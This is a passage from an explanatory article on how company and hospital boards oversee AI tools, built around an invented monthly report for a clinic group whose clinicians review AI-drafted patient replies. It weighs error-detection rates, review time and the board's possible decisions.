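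In 2019, Delaware courts let two shareholder lawsuits against company directors proceed. The state's Supreme Court allowed one against the directors of Blue Bell, whose contaminated ice cream had killed three people. The shareholder alleged that the board had no regular process for hearing about food safety, although managers had received worrying test results. In the other case, shareholders of the drug company Clovis Oncology alleged that its directors had received but ignored signs that the company was overstating the results of a cancer drug trial.

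Shareholders rarely win such cases, because they have to prove bad faith and not just poor judgement. Many American hospitals are non-profits without shareholders. Their directors have broadly similar duties under state law, but usually fewer people can sue them. The legal minimum is therefore low, and a board may meet it while still overseeing its AI badly.

In a 2025 Deloitte survey of directors and executives from many industries, about a third said AI was not on their board's agenda, and about two thirds said their board had little or no knowledge or experience of it. Both shares had fallen since the previous survey. But boards with AI on the agenda may discuss only strategy, and not whether reviewers catch errors.

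The number of sign-offs is the easiest figure for managers to give a board. At the clinic group's assumed error rate, a slide reading "1,000 drafts reviewed today, 100% signed by a clinician" would be equally accurate if reviewers had caught 27 of the 30 wrong drafts or none of them. Cigna could have shown its directors a similar slide about 300,000 denials. Directors can see from the number of approvals how much the organisation depends on the tool, but they need other figures to know whether that dependence is safe.

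### A one-page report for the clinic group

The report below is invented and covers one month of 20 working days. In the spring, the committee raised the volume from 100 to 240 drafts a day after reviewers caught 96 of 100 planted errors. In the latest test, they caught only 70.

| Line | This month | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 70 of 100 planted errors (plausible range 60% to 78%). Wrong facts: 45 of 50. Omissions: 25 of 50. The approval requires 90%. | Whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the tool |
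| Estimated wrong replies sent | 43 to 60 out of 4,800, compared with about 48 if staff wrote every reply themselves | Whether patients are better off with the tool |
| Review time | Average of 42 seconds per draft. The plan allows 76. Reviewers used 168 of 400 paid minutes a day. | Whether to pay for more time or protect the time already paid for |
| Main rejection reasons | 480 rejections: style 270, wrong fact 95, missing fact 60, unsafe advice 30, other 25 | Which fix to fund, and what to demand from the vendor |
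| Unresolved hazards | (1) Drafts skip a patient's second question. (2) The vendor's update used discontinued medicines. The old version is back in use, and nobody has tested the vendor's fix. | Whether to accept a hazard for now, and until what date |
| Named owners | Hazard 1: Dr Ruth Osei, new screen by 1 March. Hazard 2: Tom Reyes, test of the fix by 15 February. Dr Osei can switch the tool off. | Whom to ask at the next meeting, and whether they have enough authority |

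The second line needs a range because the detection rate in daily work may be closer to 58% than 70%, depending on how many of the AI's real errors are omissions. Of 144 wrong drafts a month (3% of 4,800), 43 get through at 70% and 60 at 58%. Without the tool, staff would send 48 wrong replies, again assuming a 1% error rate. On these figures the board can't be sure that the tool is safer than working without it.

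A director who saw only the low detection rate might vote for more reviewers. That could be an expensive mistake, because according to the third line, the current reviewers aren't using the minutes they already have. The log may miss some of their work, such as reading a chart before opening the message, or clinics may be filling the time with appointments. Someone has to ask the reviewers how they use the time before the board spends more.

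Directors need similar care with the rejection reasons, which can understate omissions. Reviewers coded 60 drafts as missing a fact and 95 as having a wrong fact, but the seeded-error test suggests that omissions aren't the smaller problem. Reviewers miss half of the planted omissions, and they can't record a reason for an error they haven't noticed.

The board could switch the tool off, which would cut wrong replies from 60 to 48 a month if the higher estimate is right, or raise them from 43 to 48 if the lower one is. It could also pay for a screen that lists the patient's questions beside the draft. If that raised detection of omissions from 50% to 80%, and four fifths of errors are omissions, about 26 wrong replies would go out each month instead of 60. That would be a much larger reduction than switching the tool off would bring, but nobody knows yet whether the screen works.

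A cautious board would approve the screen, tell managers to protect the review time, and support returning to 100 drafts a day until a new test is complete. The committee has to reconsider its approval in any case, because the detection rate has fallen below 90%.

The group's safety lead should compile the report, because Dr Osei would be assessing her own project and the vendor has a product to sell. The lead should calculate each line the same way every month and explain any change of method. Otherwise, a switch to easier planted errors could make it look as if the reviewers had improved.

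The minutes should record what the board decided, who will do it and by when, because a court or regulator may read them alongside the report. If directors saw a detection rate of 70% and ordered a fix and a new test, the minutes would help to show that they were doing their job. They would also help to show that directors knew about the problem and left it alone if the same figure appeared for six months without a decision.
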